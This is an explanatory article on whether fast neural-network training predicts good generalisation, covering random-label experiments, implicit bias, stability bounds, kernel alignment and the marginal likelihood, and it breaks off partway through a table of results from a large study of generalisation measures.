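# Does fast training predict good generalisation? Optimisation geometry and implicit regularisation in deep networks

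## What does it mean to ask whether fast training predicts generalisation?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that fits large neural networks to data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "frog". Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs agree with a collection of examples that come with the right answers. How long this takes depends on the network, the data and the optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts the weights. Training is expensive, so engineers have worked hard to shorten it. Researchers also study generalisation, which is how well the trained network does on examples outside the training set. The question is whether the conditions that make training fast also help to explain why a network generalises.

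The optimiser reduces the training loss, which is the average error on the training examples. Test error is the error on new examples from the same source, meaning that training and new examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). Researchers cannot compute the error rate over the whole distribution, so they estimate it on a held-back test set. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error.

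A small generalisation gap does not by itself mean that a network performs well. A network that guesses among ten equally common classes gets about 90 per cent of both the training and test sets wrong, so its gap is close to zero. The gap equals the test error only when the training error is zero, as it is under interpolation, where the network fits every training example exactly.

Nearly all optimisers for neural networks are variants of gradient descent. At each step the optimiser computes the gradient, a list of the slopes of the training loss with respect to each weight, and moves the weights a short distance downhill:

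w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w denotes the weights, L the training loss and η the learning rate, which sets the step size. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all the training examples, so the optimiser usually estimates it from a mini-batch, a small random subset of perhaps a hundred examples. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). An epoch is one full pass through the training set.

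### Networks that can fit anything

Classical statistics gives a reason to expect a network with more weights than training examples to generalise poorly. Capacity is how flexibly a family of functions can fit data. If the family can fit any labels, a perfect training score is weak evidence of performance on new examples, because the family could have fitted random labels just as well. The theory guarantees a small generalisation gap when capacity is low relative to the number of examples, and modern networks seem far from meeting that condition.

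In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained the same networks with the same optimiser settings on two versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. One version had the true labels, and the other had every label replaced with a random one. The table gives their results without the usual safeguards against overfitting (random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights). Every network in the table reached 100 per cent training accuracy on the true labels.

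| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100.0% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
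| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, a design for images. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network during training. Test accuracy after training on random labels is necessarily at chance level. On the larger ImageNet dataset, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network also fitted 95.20 per cent of random labels without any retuning.

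Architecture, number of weights, optimiser and learning rate were the same in both conditions, but the generalisation gap was about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random labels, so those shared features alone cannot explain the difference. Nor can the classical bounds be rescued by supposing that SGD reaches only a small set of functions, because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, training error on the random labels would then have been high. The classical theorems are still true, but their guarantee does not cover these networks, which leaves open why they generalise at all. The table supports the same point, since the largest network in it has one of the worst test accuracies on true labels.

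Explicit regularisation does not fully explain generalisation either. With both regularisers on, the small Inception network reached 89.05 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10, about three points more than without them. Removing all explicit regularisation reduced accuracy much more on ImageNet, from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, but that is still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing.

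Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor, and from this Zhang and colleagues concluded that the reasons why optimisation is easy must differ from the true cause of generalisation. That conclusion is slightly too strong. The experiment shows that easy optimisation is insufficient for generalisation, but it doesn't rule out a connection between them. When they corrupted only a fraction of the labels, training slowed modestly and test error rose sharply as that fraction grew. On the other hand, the networks began to fit images of pure random noise sooner than real photographs with random labels, although neither data set contains anything that could carry over to new examples.

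Perhaps it should not have been so surprising that models can fit their training data perfectly and still generalise. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), a set of research notes, points out that boosting, an older method that adds up many weak classifiers, had kept improving on new data after its fit to the training data stopped changing.

Interpolation is also a poor description of today's largest language models. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of the random-data test to transformers, the network design behind these models. They trained on random bit strings and found that memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate a model with 8 billion weights could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, but one such model was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. It cannot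 fit all of that text exactly, so the useful comparison for networks of this kind is between training and test losses above zero.

These capacity figures depend on how long training lasts. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on random facts for up to 40,000 epochs, with an extensive search for good optimiser settings. The width needed to memorise every fact grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. They attribute the lower capacity estimates in earlier work partly to short training. One earlier study stopped after 50 to 200 epochs, although by its own analysis saturation took around 1,000.

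### Implicit bias and implicit regularisation

If many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly and only some of them generalise, something in the training procedure must favour the good ones. Regularisation means discouraging a model from overfitting, and a penalty on large weights does this explicitly. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) suggested that the optimiser might do it implicitly. *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (2020) traces interest in this idea to that paper and the random-label study.

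Their evidence came from networks with a single hidden layer, whose width they varied. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough to bring the training error to zero. The test error kept falling as they added more units, although these could not improve the fit and, by the classical account, should have raised the test error. Even when they randomised five per cent of the labels to provoke overfitting, they saw no significant overfitting. The effect did not seem to depend on the randomness of mini-batches, since a full-batch method gave almost identical results. They took this to mean that the vast majority of perfect fits available to a large network would overfit badly, but that optimisation leads towards one of low complexity. They suspected that the right measure of complexity was some norm of the weights, that is, their overall size, but they based this on an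 analogy with a simpler model and did not test it directly.

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some interpolating solutions rather than others, even though its objective does not favour them. Implicit regularisation is an implicit bias that lowers test error. Many papers use the terms interchangeably, but an implicit bias can also leave test error unchanged or raise it.

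Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, give a clear case of a harmful implicit bias. They studied a small linear recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, keeps a fixed-size memory and predicts the next item. In their set-up, all perfect solutions make the same predictions on sequences up to the training length and can differ only on longer ones. Larger learning rates led to flatter solutions (defined below), which did worse on long sequences. The result does not concern ordinary test error, because longer sequences are not strictly new examples from the same source, but it does show that we cannot infer that a type of solution generalises from the fact that the optimiser favours it. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related complaint about the word "simple". They know of classical theorems that connect simple classes of models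 to small generalisation gaps, but of none that does the same for the simplicity of an individual model.

### Speed on a loss with two curvatures

The optimiser that settles which solution training reaches also settles how quickly it gets there. To see what governs the speed, take a loss with only two weights:

L(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²)

The minimum is at x = y = 0. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Here the directions are the two axes and the curvatures are 100 and 1, so the loss surface is a narrow valley, steep across and gentle along its floor. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, here 100, and a solution with low sharpness is called flat. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, which is also 100 here, but only because the smaller curvature is 1.

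The slopes are 100x and y, so one step of gradient descent multiplies x by (1 − 100η) and y by (1 − η). x shrinks towards zero only if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which requires η < 2/100 = 0.02. Above that limit, x overshoots zero by more at each step. At η = 0.021, for example, its multiplier is −1.1, so the error across the valley grows by 10% per step.

At η = 0.01, the multiplier for x is exactly zero, so the steep direction is finished in one step. The multiplier for y is 0.99, so y takes ln(0.01)/ln(0.99), or 459 steps, to fall to 1 per cent of its starting value. The best constant learning rate is η = 2/(100 + 1), about 0.0198, at which x and y shrink at the same rate and both reach 1 per cent after 231 steps. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the general rule that, at the best constant rate, reducing the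 error to a fraction ε takes about (κ/2) ln(1/ε) steps, where κ is the condition number.

Preconditioning gets around the limit by changing the direction of the step. It divides each slope by the curvature in that direction, so the step becomes ηx for x and ηy for y. With η = 1, both weights reach the minimum in a single step, whatever the condition number. This is Newton's method, which is exact for a quadratic. A network with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, so practical optimisers such as Adam use simpler approximations, for instance a separate scale for each weight. Curvature in a real network also changes as the weights move, and the 2/η limit then affects how training proceeds.

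### Three meanings of "fast"

"Fast" can mean that training reaches a stated loss in few steps, that it tolerates a large learning rate, or that the curvature is well conditioned. These three properties are easy to separate, although they look like one in the valley.

If both weights have curvature 100, the learning rate must still stay below 0.02, yet training finishes in a single step at 0.01. If the curvatures are instead 1 and 0.01, learning rates up to 2 are stable, a hundred times more than before, but training at η = 1 takes 459 steps. A large usable learning rate indicates low sharpness but gives no information about the condition number. The usable rate also depends on the units of the loss, since multiplying the whole loss by ten divides it by ten and leaves the path of the weights unchanged.

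The number of steps depends on the target loss. In the original valley, the loss at x = y = 1 is 50.5. One step from there at η = 0.01 reduces it to 0.49, less than 1 per cent of the starting value, although y has covered only a hundredth of its distance to the minimum. Reaching a loss of 0.005 takes 230 steps. A claim that one network trains faster than another therefore needs a target loss, and the ranking can change with the target.

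Comparisons of test accuracy have the same problem. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) compared runs that train the early layers of a network more slowly than the later ones with controls that used one learning rate for all layers. Across 21 combinations of experiment, network and base learning rate, each trained for 10 epochs, the change in test accuracy had a correlation of −0.996 with the change in final training loss. In this setting, whatever speeds up training improves test accuracy, because slower runs have not finished training. With longer training, the training loss had nearly saturated and the remaining differences in test accuracy tracked the generalisation gap instead, though that comparison rests on only three cases. The harder question is whether training speed predicts generalisation among runs that have reached the same training loss.

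In the valley, that question has a trivial answer, because there is only one minimum and every stable method ends at it with the same test error. Suppose the model has a third weight, z, which has no effect on the training loss but does affect the predictions on new examples. Every value of z now allows a perfect fit. Plain gradient descent leaves z where it started, because the slope of the training loss in z is zero. A preconditioner that mixes the coordinates can move z while it solves for x and y. Two methods can therefore reach zero training loss at different speeds and with different test errors, and the training loss can't be used to tell which is better. A network with more weights than examples has very many directions like z.

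### What the answer could be

Fast training could itself cause good generalisation. In a run with fewer steps, each training example has less opportunity to influence the weights, and one bound on the generalisation gap grows with the number of steps. If this is the main mechanism, any change that shortens training should improve generalisation, whether to the optimiser, the learning rate or the network design.

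Speed and generalisation could also share a cause in the data. *Why Momentum Really Works*, an article on gradient descent, shows how this happens in ordinary regression. Gradient descent converges fastest along directions of high curvature, where noise in the data also disturbs the solution least. When the real pattern lies along these directions, training is fast and the result is reliable. Corrupted labels would then both slow training and harm generalisation, as they did in the random-label study. On this account, a faster optimiser would not improve generalisation, because it changes the speed of training but not the data.

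The same regression example gives a reason to expect a trade-off between training speed and generalisation. Preconditioning speeds up training along the low-curvature directions, which are the most sensitive to noise. In the two-weight valley, where y is the flat direction, plain gradient descent at η = 0.01 removes only about 40 per cent of the error in y after 50 steps, while the preconditioned method removes all of it in one. The preconditioned solution is better if y carries a real pattern, but if y carries mostly noise, stopping gradient descent early gives lower test error.

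Finally, fast training and good generalisation could be unrelated, as Zhang and colleagues concluded. A correlation found in one collection of networks would then be an accident of which networks it included.

Different possibilities can hold in different settings, and a single control can act through several of them. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) found that small learning rates lead to solutions with a low weight norm, while larger ones lead to solutions with low sharpness. They proved that neither tendency alone gives the lowest generalisation error for a simple regression task on diagonal linear networks, a simplified model. Raising the learning rate therefore changes both the speed of training and at least two properties of the solution.

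## Why might fast training imply good generalisation?

Theorists have given three main arguments for expecting a quickly trained network to generalise. Speed means the sum of the learning rates over a run in one argument, the number of steps needed to fit the labels in another, and the number of examples a model needs before it predicts the next one well in the third. Each argument holds under its own premises, so the main question is how much of ordinary training meets them.

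### Algorithmic stability

A network that memorises its training data depends heavily on the particular examples in it. Suppose we replace one training example with another and train again. If the second network makes almost the same predictions as the first, no single example mattered much. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, turned this idea into a bound on the generalisation gap of SGD. A training algorithm A is ε-uniformly stable if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in a single example, and for every possible example z,

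E[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε

Here A(S) is the weights that the algorithm produces from S, and f(w; z) is the loss of weights w on example z. The average is over the algorithm's randomness, such as the order in which it processes the examples.

The expected generalisation gap of such an algorithm is at most ε. Suppose we train one network on a set that contains z, and a second on the same set with z replaced by a fresh draw from the same source. Since z is a training example for the first network but new to the second, the first network's average loss on z is the training loss, and the second's is the test error (measured here as a loss). Stability limits the difference between them to ε.

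The remaining step is to show that SGD is stable. Hardt and colleagues start with convex losses, whose curvature is never negative. They assume that the loss on any example has slope at most L (a constant here, not the training loss) and curvature at most β, and that the learning rate is at most 2/β. They compare SGD runs on S and S′ that start from the same weights, make the same random choices and use one example per step. The distance between the two runs' weights is δ.

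- With probability 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of examples, the step uses an example that S and S′ share. The distance δ does not grow. In the two-weight valley, for instance, the multipliers for x and y apply equally to the differences between two runs, so neither difference grows when η is below 0.02.
- With probability 1/n, the step uses the example on which the data sets differ. Each run moves by at most ηL, so δ grows by at most 2ηL.

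On average, then, δ grows by at most 2ηL/n per step. Adding up T steps and multiplying by L, to turn a distance between weights into a difference in loss, gives

generalisation gap ≤ (2L²/n) × (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)

With L = 1, η = 0.01 and 50,000 examples, each epoch is 50,000 steps and adds 0.02 to the bound. After 50 epochs the bound reaches 1, which guarantees nothing if the loss lies between 0 and 1. The number of examples cancels out, so at a fixed learning rate and number of epochs, more data does not improve the bound.

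The bound depends on the sum of the learning rates. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves it unchanged, and so does the reverse, which is how an engineer would normally speed up training. Hardt and colleagues also combined the bound with a classical result on how fast SGD reduces a convex training loss. If the learning rate is set to suit the length of the run, the expected test error exceeds the lowest possible training loss by at most

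(DL/√n) × √((n + 2T)/T)

where D is the distance from the starting point to the minimum and the final weights are an average over the run. The second factor is √3 after one epoch and falls towards √2 as the number of steps grows without limit. In the convex case, therefore, a longer run with smaller steps has a slightly better guarantee than a short one. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some γ > 0 in every direction, the gap is at most 2L²/(γn) however long training lasts.

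Neural networks have non-convex losses. Where the curvature is −β, a step multiplies the distance between two runs by (1 + ηβ), even when both use the same example. With β = 1 and a constant learning rate of 0.1, a thousand such steps would multiply the distance by more than 10⁴¹. Hardt and colleagues control this growth by requiring the learning rate at step t to be at most c/t. With c = 0.1, the same thousand steps multiply the distance by only about 2. For losses between 0 and 1, they obtain

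generalisation gap ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) × T^(βc/(βc+1))

When βc = 1, the bound grows as √T/n, so training can run for many epochs before the bound becomes useless. The proof also uses the fact that SGD usually takes many steps before it samples the one example that differs between the two data sets. Until then the two runs are identical, and by the time they separate the learning rate has become small.

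This schedule makes training very slow. A thousand steps at 0.1/t add up to a total step size of about 0.75, against 100 at a constant rate of 0.1. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, note that practitioners rarely use it because it is so slow. They proved a bound that allows the learning rate to fall more slowly, for networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. The class such a network assigns depends only on the direction of its weight vector. When the power is three, the learning rate can fall as 1/√t, and each step changes the direction in proportion to the learning rate times the length of the weight vector. The proof relies on that length shrinking during training, so that the changes of direction fall off roughly as 1/t. In their test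 on CIFAR-10, the 1/√t schedule trained faster and reached better test accuracy than 1/t. However, their theorem assumes noisy labels and a training loss that never falls below half of the best loss achievable on new data, so it excludes interpolation, the case that made generalisation puzzling.

Two further cases show how much the proofs rely on their assumptions. Full-batch gradient descent uses every example at every step, so the two runs separate at once, and Hardt and colleagues could not prove reasonable stability for it on non-convex losses. Yet in the hidden-unit experiments of Neyshabur and colleagues, a full-batch method gave almost the same results as SGD. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) reports that rounding the weights to limited precision after each step can also push two runs apart, even when the loss is convex, and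 that the stability measure can then grow with the square of the number of steps.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on pairs of identical networks, trained with the same random seed on data sets that differed in one example. They used convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a recurrent network on text. The distance between the two sets of weights grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allows exponential growth, so the bounds are very pessimistic. The distance and the generalisation gap tended to rise together, as the argument requires. Halving the learning rate also roughly halved the gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10. These runs were compared after the same number of epochs, when those with smaller steps had made less progress on the training data. The result supports the dependence on total step size, but the slower runs had the smaller gaps.

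Hardt and colleagues nevertheless concluded that "fast training time by itself is sufficient to prevent overfitting", and that the fastest-training models should also generalise best. The first claim accurately summarises the theorem if "fast" means a small total step size. The second doesn't follow, because an upper bound on the generalisation gap gives no reason to think that a slowly trained model generalises badly. They acknowledge that the second claim would need a lower bound on the gap. *Stability of SGD* (2021) gives tighter bounds for particular data distributions, but still lists data-dependent lower bounds as an open question.

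### The labels are missing from the stability bounds

Uniform stability must hold for every data set, including one with random labels. The bound is therefore the same for a set of photographs whether their labels are true or random, if the learning rates and the number of steps are the same. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) raises this objection in light of the random-label experiment, whose results show that it is serious.

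The small Inception network had a generalisation gap of about 90 points on random labels, so any valid bound for a run of that length must be at least 0.9. Training on true labels was faster by only a small constant factor, and bounds of this type shrink at most in proportion to the total step size. If random labels had taken three times as long, the bound for true labels could be no lower than 0.3, but the actual gap was 0.14. The difference in training time is therefore too small to explain the difference in generalisation.

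The natural fix is to average over data sets drawn from the real distribution instead of taking the worst case. *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kuzborskij and Lampert, 2017) does this for SGD. In the convex case, its bound depends on how far the loss at the starting weights is above its minimum. In the non-convex case, it replaces β, the largest curvature anywhere, with a quantity that depends on the average curvature and the loss at the starting point, and on the noise in the gradients. Starting in a flat region with low loss therefore gives a better guarantee, which suggests a way to choose between pretrained networks.

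Their result covers a single pass through the data, whereas networks usually need many epochs to interpolate. It is also unclear how much the result helps with random labels. An untrained network performs at about chance level on both true and random labels, so the loss at a random starting point can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

A more recent refinement tracks the whole path of training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, analysed gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the learning rate shrinks to zero. The main term in their bound is

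Γ = (2/n) × √(fall in training loss) × √(Σᵢ ∫ ‖gᵢ(t)‖² dt)

where gᵢ(t) is the gradient of the loss on example i at time t. The integral adds up how strongly each example pulls on the weights over the run. If the network fits an example early, its gradient shrinks and the integral almost stops growing. If the labels are random, the gradients stay large for longer.

Γ can be computed without test data. Chen and colleagues trained a network with 400 hidden units on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, and Γ tracked the generalisation gap during training. An older bound based on the size of the weights came to 12,557 for the same network, which is far too large to be useful for an error rate. When they corrupted some of the labels, Γ and the gap rose together. For non-convex losses, however, the full bound has a second term, which is of order √(T/n) in long runs, where T is now the total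 training time. Once T is comparable to n, the bound is uninformative even if Γ still tracks the gap. The evidence therefore supports Γ better as a measurement than as a theorem, and it does support a link between fast fitting and a small gap when the labels vary.

### Alignment between labels and curvature

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) explains exactly how the labels affect training speed for networks with a single, very wide hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Full-batch gradient descent with a very small learning rate trains the weights into this layer on the squared error, while the output weights stay fixed.

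In a network this wide, each weight moves so little that the network behaves almost like a linear model. This is the lazy regime, in which a fixed similarity function between inputs, the neural tangent kernel, governs training. Let H be the matrix of similarities between the n training inputs (it is not the Hessian, though the two are related). For inputs xᵢ scaled to length 1, its entries are

Hᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ)) / 2π

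An input has similarity 1/2 with itself, and two perpendicular inputs have similarity 0.

Let y be the list of the n labels and u the list of the network's predictions. A step of gradient descent changes the predictions by −ηH(u − y). Correcting the error on one image also changes the predictions on similar images, by an amount that depends on their similarity. The residual y − u is therefore multiplied by (I − ηH) at every step, where I is the identity matrix. If H has eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, then after k steps from a starting prediction near zero,

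‖y − u(k)‖ ≈ √( Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ (vᵢ·y)² )

Each eigenvector vᵢ is a pattern of labels across the training set, and vᵢ·y measures how much of that pattern the labels contain. Gradient descent fits patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

The same quantities appear in the bound on the test error. For a loss between 0 and 1, the test error of the fully trained network is, with high probability, at most

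√(2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n) + a term that shrinks as n grows, where yᵀH⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ

The bound comes from the distance that the weights move during training. In the linear model, the squared length of their total movement is exactly yᵀH⁻¹y, so the weights must move far to fit labels that align with eigenvectors of H with small eigenvalues. Arora and colleagues then show that the family of networks within a given distance of the starting weights has a limited ability to fit random labels, proportional to that distance. If the weights move only a short distance, the gap between training and test error is therefore small, and since the training error is zero, the test error is small too.

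Suppose a training set's H has just two eigenvalues, 0.5 and 0.005, and η = 1. A label vector of length 1 can lie along one eigenvector or be a mixture of both.

| Where the labels lie | Steps until the residual is 1% | yᵀH⁻¹y | Bound, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector with λ = 0.5 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Eigenvector with λ = 0.005 | 919 | 200 | 10 |
| 90% of squared length on λ = 0.5, 10% on λ = 0.005 | 690 | 21.8 | 3.3 |

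In the first row the residual halves at every step, so after seven steps it is about 0.008 of its initial size. In the second it shrinks by only half a per cent per step. The curvature is identical in all three rows, because the non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian in this linear model are the eigenvalues of H. Sharpness, the largest stable learning rate and the condition number are therefore also identical, and none of them could predict which labels lead to good generalisation. Whether labels do so depends on how well they match the curvature. A preconditioned optimiser could also remove the difference in speed between the first two rows without changing the labels.

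As in the valley, the comparison depends on the target loss. Training takes 4 steps to reach 10 per cent of the starting loss on the mixed labels, and 2 steps on labels that lie entirely in the direction of the large eigenvalue. Yet the small component of the mixed labels that is learned slowly accounts for most of their yᵀH⁻¹y.

Arora and colleagues computed H for pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The true labels lay mostly on eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly across all eigenvectors, which explains why networks fit random labels more slowly. As they replaced more of the true labels with random ones, the measure in the bound rose along with the test error. They could calculate this measure from the training data alone, without training a network.

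The formula also shows why the bound gives no false guarantee for random labels. The eigenvalues of H add up to n/2, so they average 1/2, and their reciprocals average at least 2. For random labels of +1 and −1, yᵀH⁻¹y is therefore at least 2n on average, which makes the main term of the bound about 2 or more, too large to guarantee anything. If the labels instead come from a smooth function of the input, such as a linear function or a low even power of a linear function, Arora and colleagues prove that yᵀH⁻¹y stays below a constant however many examples there are, so the bound falls as 1/√n.

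This is the clearest case of speed and generalisation having a common cause, but the connection holds for different labels on the same inputs and can fail when the inputs change. If all the training inputs are perpendicular to one another, H is the identity matrix divided by 2, and its condition number is 1, the best possible. With η = 2, a single step fits any labels exactly. Yet the prediction for a new input perpendicular to all the training inputs is zero, so the network does not generalise to it. Images of pure noise, once centred, come close to this case, which may be why Zhang and colleagues found that networks began to fit them sooner than real photographs with random labels.

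The example also limits the inference by Chen and colleagues that, in wide networks, a smaller condition number of the kernel gives both faster convergence and better generalisation. They base this on a bound on Γ in terms of the condition number, and it is correct as a statement about an upper bound, but perpendicular inputs have the smallest possible condition number and no generalisation. Their bound for kernel regression is more informative because it contains yᵀK⁻¹y, where K is the kernel matrix, and so depends on the labels. It also contains the square root of the largest similarity of an input with itself. Multiplying the network's output by 2 makes K four times larger and speeds up training at the same learning rate, as long as training stays stable. The two factors in the bound then change in opposite directions and cancel, as they should, because kernel regression makes the same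 predictions after this rescaling.

The greatest weakness of the kernel argument is its assumption about width. The theorem on training speed requires the hidden layer's width to grow at least as the seventh power of the number of examples, so a thousand examples would need more than 10²¹ units. Real networks are far narrower, and their kernels change during training. In their review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) confirm that generalisation in the lazy regime reduces to how well the target matches the kernel's eigenvectors, but add that practical networks often operate far from this regime. In the rich regime, the kernel moves towards the target as the network learns, so a poor match with the initial kernel need not mean poor generalisation.

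### The marginal likelihood

The argument in Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, comes from Bayesian statistics and doesn't begin with an optimiser. In this setting a model consists of a network design together with a prior, which is a probability distribution over its weights before it has seen any data. Its marginal likelihood is the probability it gives to the whole training set, averaged over weights θ drawn from the prior:

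P(D) = ∫ P(D | θ) P(θ) dθ

Bayesian statisticians use the marginal likelihood to choose between models. A very rigid model assigns the observed data a low probability, and so does a very flexible one, because it spreads its probability over so many possible data sets.

The rules of probability allow us to write the same number as a product, taking the examples D₁, …, Dₙ one at a time. Taking logarithms gives

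log P(D) = log P(D₁) + log P(D₂ | D₁) + … + log P(Dₙ | D₁, …, Dₙ₋₁)

Each term is the log probability the model gives to the next example after updating on all the earlier ones. Its negative is the model's prediction loss on an example it has not yet seen. If we plot these losses against the number of examples, the area under the curve is −log P(D). A model whose predictions become accurate after a few examples has a small area under its curve and a high marginal likelihood.

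Suppose a model gives the correct labels of three successive examples probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Its marginal likelihood is the product, 0.36, and its losses add up to 1.02. A model that guesses evenly between two labels each time has a marginal likelihood of 0.125 and a total loss of 2.08. Here learning quickly is nearly the same as generalising well, because each loss is measured on a new example.

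The area does not always rank models by their final performance, though. If model C gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95, its marginal likelihood is only 0.09, a quarter of model A's, because the early mistake counts as much as the later predictions. Yet its last prediction is better than model A's. Someone who will use the model after training cares only about the end of the curve, but the marginal likelihood can favour a model with a good prior over one that ends up with a lower test error. Lyle and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a model by marginal likelihood and minimising test error are subtly different problems.

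They connect this with ordinary training by estimating the sum from networks trained by gradient descent. For linear models with noiseless data, if the starting weights are drawn from the prior and the model is trained to convergence on the first i − 1 examples, the final weights are an exact random draw from the model's updated distribution over weights. They record the loss on example i, then repeat with one more example. The sum of these losses gives a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The bound falls short by the total shift in the distribution over weights as each example is added, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive distributions. Averaging the predictions of several networks before taking the logarithm makes the bound tighter. The same procedure works for infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime, where yᵀH⁻¹y also appears in the marginal likelihood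 as the term that measures fit to the data.

Lyle and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic regression problem with 30 input features, of which only the first 15 were informative. Every version of the estimator selected the model that used exactly those 15. On MNIST, the method ranked an infinitely wide convolutional network above a fully connected one, as expected for images.

In this exact version, speed means the number of examples a model needs. The procedure trains to convergence after each new example, so the number of gradient steps does not affect the result, and a faster optimiser that reached the same solutions would give the same sum. Ordinary SGD instead takes one step per mini-batch without converging. It also returns to the same examples in later epochs, so the loss on each mini-batch measures performance on new data only in the first epoch.

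For ordinary networks, Lyle and colleagues therefore conjecture that training loss falls quickly when an update on one mini-batch also reduces the loss on the rest of the training set. The patterns shared across those examples should then help on new ones too. If each update helps only with its own mini-batch, as one would expect with random labels, training is slow and the network learns little that helps on new examples. The perpendicular inputs above are an exception, because training on them is fast even though fitting one does nothing for the others, so the conjecture is more plausible for comparing network designs on the same data than as a general rule. Lyle and colleagues supported it with what they described as preliminary evidence, a correlation between the sum of training losses and test loss among small convolutional networks on images of clothing.

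## Do networks that train faster have lower test error?

The arguments in the previous section hold for convex losses, very wide networks or exact Bayesian updating. To find out whether speed predicts generalisation in ordinary networks, researchers have trained many of them and compared each one's training speed with its test error. Their answers differ, mostly because they varied different settings and stopped training at different points.

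### Thousands of networks stopped at the same loss

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and varied seven hyperparameters (settings fixed before training): batch size, learning rate, optimiser, depth (number of layers), width (channels per layer) and two explicit regularisers, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off a random share of units at each step). Three values for each hyperparameter gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Five repetitions and a further set trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, brought the total to more than 10,000.

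Jiang and colleagues trained the networks to a training loss of 0.01. The loss was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so 0.01 corresponds to a probability of about 99 per cent. They discarded the networks that never reached this loss, which were fewer than 5 per cent of the total. The rest classified more than 99 per cent of the training images correctly, so their generalisation gaps were within about one percentage point of their test errors.

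Jiang and colleagues then asked how well various quantities, including the number of training steps, predicted the gap. They used Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Take every pair of networks and score it +1 if the network with the higher value of the quantity also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. τ is the average score:

τ = average over pairs of sign(μ₁ − μ₂) × sign(g₁ − g₂)

where μ is the quantity and g is the gap. Suppose three networks need 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 steps and have gaps of 12, 9 and 10 points. In two of the three pairs the slower network has the smaller gap, so τ = (−1 − 1 + 1)/3 = −1/3.

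A high τ can mislead if one hyperparameter strongly affects the gap, as depth did here. A quantity that ranked the networks perfectly by depth, and otherwise at random, would reach τ = 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed a controlled average, Ψ. For each of seven hyperparameters, such as batch size, they calculated τ within groups of three networks that differed only in that hyperparameter, then averaged over the groups. Ψ is the mean of these seven averages. The quantity that captures only depth has Ψ = 0.11.

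The table compares two measures of speed with two other measures that did well. Gradient noise is the variance of the gradient at the end of training. The sharpness measure depends on how far the weights can move in the worst direction, relative to their size, before the training error reaches 10 per cent.

| Hyperparameter varied | Steps to loss 0.1 | Steps from loss 0.1 to 0.01 | Final gradient noise | Best sharpness measure |
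|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | −0.664 | −0.151 | 0.452 | 0.570 |
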